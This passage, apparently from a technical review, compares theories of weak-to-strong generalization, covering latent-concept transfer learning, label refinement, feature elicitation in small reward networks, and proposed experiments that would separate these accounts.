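*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival theory, which predicts that training on a weak model's outputs usually leaves a permanent error. The theory treats a language model as a mixture of latent concepts, such as personas, styles or ways of solving a problem. Given a prompt, the model in effect picks a concept and writes a response that fits it. The strong model already has good versions of all the concepts but picks the desired one too rarely, while the weak model picks the right concept but carries it out badly.

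In their example, the target concept is talking like a pirate. Falcon 7B, the teacher, was asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered like a pirate but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A student should learn the style from this answer without learning the mistake.

They prove their result for a simplified model in which outputs are numbers. Write a for the teacher's squared bias, b for the untrained student's, and η for how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. Then

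student's expected squared error ≥ (a + η²b)/(1 + η)².

If a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the right-hand side is at least 0.24 for every η. More training data from the same teacher does not help, because the student combines two biased sources.

Their alternative is to refine the labels. The untrained strong model sees several of the teacher's examples, infers the concept and writes its own answer to each new prompt. The student then trains on those answers. With Llama 2 7B as the teacher and GPT-4o-mini as the student, this method scored 7.33 out of 10 for content and 7.99 for pirate style on 100 questions. Training GPT-3.5 on the teacher's answers and then GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5's answers scored slightly higher for style, at 8.42, but only 3.79 for content.

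The 2024 paper concludes that refinement overcomes the limits of training on weak outputs. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this, because the strong model has to infer the concept from imperfect examples and sometimes infers the wrong one. If it infers the pirate persona 90% of the time, about a tenth of the refined answers will be in another style, however many prompts it answers. In the earlier theorem, this error shrinks exponentially as the number of examples in the prompt grows, so the two results are compatible if that number is fixed.

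The later paper also describes an idealised procedure without this bias. It uses the strong model to estimate the concepts and the weak model to estimate how often to use each one, then combines the two estimates. The researchers call the procedure impractical for tasks such as mathematics, but they approximated it in a small persona test by grouping GPT-4o-mini's responses and training the student on the group closest to the teacher's responses. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy.

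These negative results do not contradict the expansion theorems. The biased teacher in the simplified model makes nearly the same mistake on every prompt close to a given one, so expansion would not predict that the student corrects its errors either. The disagreement is about which kind of teacher is typical. Somerstep and colleagues also set a higher standard for success, arguing that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student performs better than it did before training. Gemma 2B's student on GSM8K shows why this standard matters.

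### Features the student already has

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study what happens inside a student during training. Their models are small two-layer networks that learn a reward, which is a score for each prompt-response pair. The true reward is a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on a single direction in the input space. The teacher has already learned the direction for one task. The student's earlier training has only narrowed that direction down to a smaller subspace.

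The paper proves that the student can find the direction from the teacher's scores, and that the number of examples it needs grows with the size of the subspace rather than the whole input space. If the subspace has s dimensions and the whole space has d, the student needs about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In one of the cases the paper covers, the teacher needs about d²s. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, these come to 1,000 and 10 billion. Under further conditions, the student also keeps what it had learned about other tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning can make it forget tasks with similar directions.

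The theory describes how a student uses knowledge it already has, but it does not establish pseudolabel correction. The theorem's bound on the student's accuracy depends on the teacher's error, so it does not guarantee that the student finds the direction more accurately than the teacher. The student also scores responses rather than writing them, and the experiments use only synthetic data.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

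The accounts make different predictions if we change one thing at a time:

| Change | Expansion | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Move the teacher's mistakes into whole families of paraphrases, with α fixed | No correction predicted in those families | Coupling: right answers can still reach them from unrelated prompts |
| Add pseudolabels from the same biased teacher, in regions where c is close to 1 | Error can approach zero if the student is consistent | Latent concepts: error levels off above zero |
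| Compare two students with equal α, c and consistency but different earlier training | Same bound if they disagree with the teacher equally often | Feature elicitation: the student that has narrowed the task down further needs fewer examples |
| Test abilities that the training did not target | No prediction | Latent concepts: accuracy falls as the style transfers; feature elicitation: other abilities can survive |

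The first comparison is the easiest to run, because it needs only one teacher, one student and two arrangements of the same questions. It should use questions that the untrained student sometimes answers correctly. Otherwise the student could fail with both training sets for lack of output coverage, and we would learn nothing about expansion or coupling.
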